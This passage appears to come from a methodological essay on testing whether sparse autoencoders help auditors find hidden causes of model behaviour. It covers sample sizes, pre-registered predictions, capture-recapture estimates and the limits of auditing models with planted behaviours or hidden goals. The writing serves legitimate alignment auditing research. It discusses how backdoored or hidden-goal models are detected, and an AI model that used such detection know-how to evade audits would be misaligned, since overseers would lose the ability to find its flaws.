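n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and p̄ is their average. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7:

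n = (1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678)² / 0.04 ≈ 93

The organisers therefore need about 93 audits in each group, or 186 in total. With 20 in each group, they would detect the rise about a quarter of the time. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 390 audits in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

The formula assumes that the audits are independent. Running the same agent 93 times on one model would show whether the SAE helps with that model, not whether it helps in general. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours, so even a collection that large would provide limited evidence about new behaviours. Hiring enough people to do the audits would also be expensive, and cheaper AI agents may not make good use of the SAE's clues.

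### Predictions about ordinary models

Researchers can avoid planted behaviour by making predictions about an ordinary model. For example, several teams could study what makes a chatbot refuse harmless requests. Each team would use its tools to list possible causes and publish a precise prediction for each, such as "replacing the name of a medicine with the name of a food will cut refusals by at least 20 percentage points". A separate group would then test all the predictions without knowing which team made them.

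Peng, Kleinberg and Garg set a partial precedent by deriving three predictions about SAEs from their theory before testing them. One was that general concepts such as "begins with a" would reappear in the largest SAEs, and they did. Publishing predictions before testing them goes further, because readers can also count the ones that fail.

Teams could improve their scores by predicting the obvious, for example that turning up a latent for French will make the model write in French. To prevent this, the organisers could use a language model to rate how likely each prediction is, without showing it the activations, and give credit only for predictions rated unlikely. They should also mix in some plausible predictions that didn't come from any tool. If 30% of those come true, a team with a success rate of 35% has done only slightly better than plausible guessing.

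The most convincing intervention is to change the prompt, because this doesn't depend on the SAE. If a team can test a variable only by steering with the latent that suggested it, success shows that the latent's direction affects the model, but the team may still have described that direction wrongly.

This design can measure precision and marginal finds, but not recall, because nobody knows how many causes there are. That number can be estimated the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many of the next catch have marks. Similarly, if two methods find *a* and *b* variables, with *m* in common, the estimated total is about *ab/m*.

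In the invented example, the language model failed to guess 50 variables. The neurons revealed 20 of these and the SAE 25, with 17 in common, so the estimate would be 20 × 25 / 17, or about 29. This is too low because the neurons and the SAE tend to reveal the same easy variables. Such an estimate therefore doesn't show that few variables remain undiscovered.

### Somebody thought of every planted variable

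The main difficulty with planted behaviour and withheld lists is that a person or a language model had to think of each item. Another language model may therefore guess the items easily, which leaves the SAE with little to add. A real unknown might be much harder to guess, and an SAE might be more useful there. But planting can also make an SAE look better than it is, because narrow training leaves traces in the activations. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

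One remedy is to have several people and language models guess the variables first, then keep only those that none of them named. In the invented example, this leaves 50 variables, of which the SAE finds 50% and the neurons 40%. The organisers could also generate behaviours by combining random triggers and responses that common sense would not connect. But random combinations may not resemble the problems that arise in ordinary training.

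The test could also use old models with flaws that people discovered only after release. Nobody planted these flaws, and the organisers know what they are. However, a newer language model's training data may describe them, so the guesser would need to be a model whose training ended before the discovery. Such a model would be weaker than the ones auditors can use today.

### Which results would matter

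The strongest evidence for the claim would be that, across many models and behaviours, people using an SAE find more unguessed variables than people who spend the same amount studying neurons or using language model agents. SAEs with random parts would have to do clearly worse, and interventions would have to confirm what people found. The result would be especially impressive if the extra variables included some that language models had rated unlikely.

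The claim would be less credible if neurons or language model agents found at least as many variables as SAEs for the same money, in a test large enough to detect a useful difference. A placebo SAE that helped people as much as a trained one would also count against it. A low share of marginal finds would weaken the case for adding SAEs to an auditor's existing tools, but it would not refute the claim by itself, because the SAE could still be the best single tool, as in the invented example.

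High recall wouldn't support the claim if a language model could guess the same variables, and neither would beating auditors who could only chat with the model being audited. A failure with one SAE might be due to its size or training, so the organisers should let supporters of SAEs choose the design before the test begins. They should also run separate tests on collections of text and on the inner workings of models, because an SAE could be the best way to find out why people click on headlines but a poor way to find out whether a chatbot has a hidden goal.
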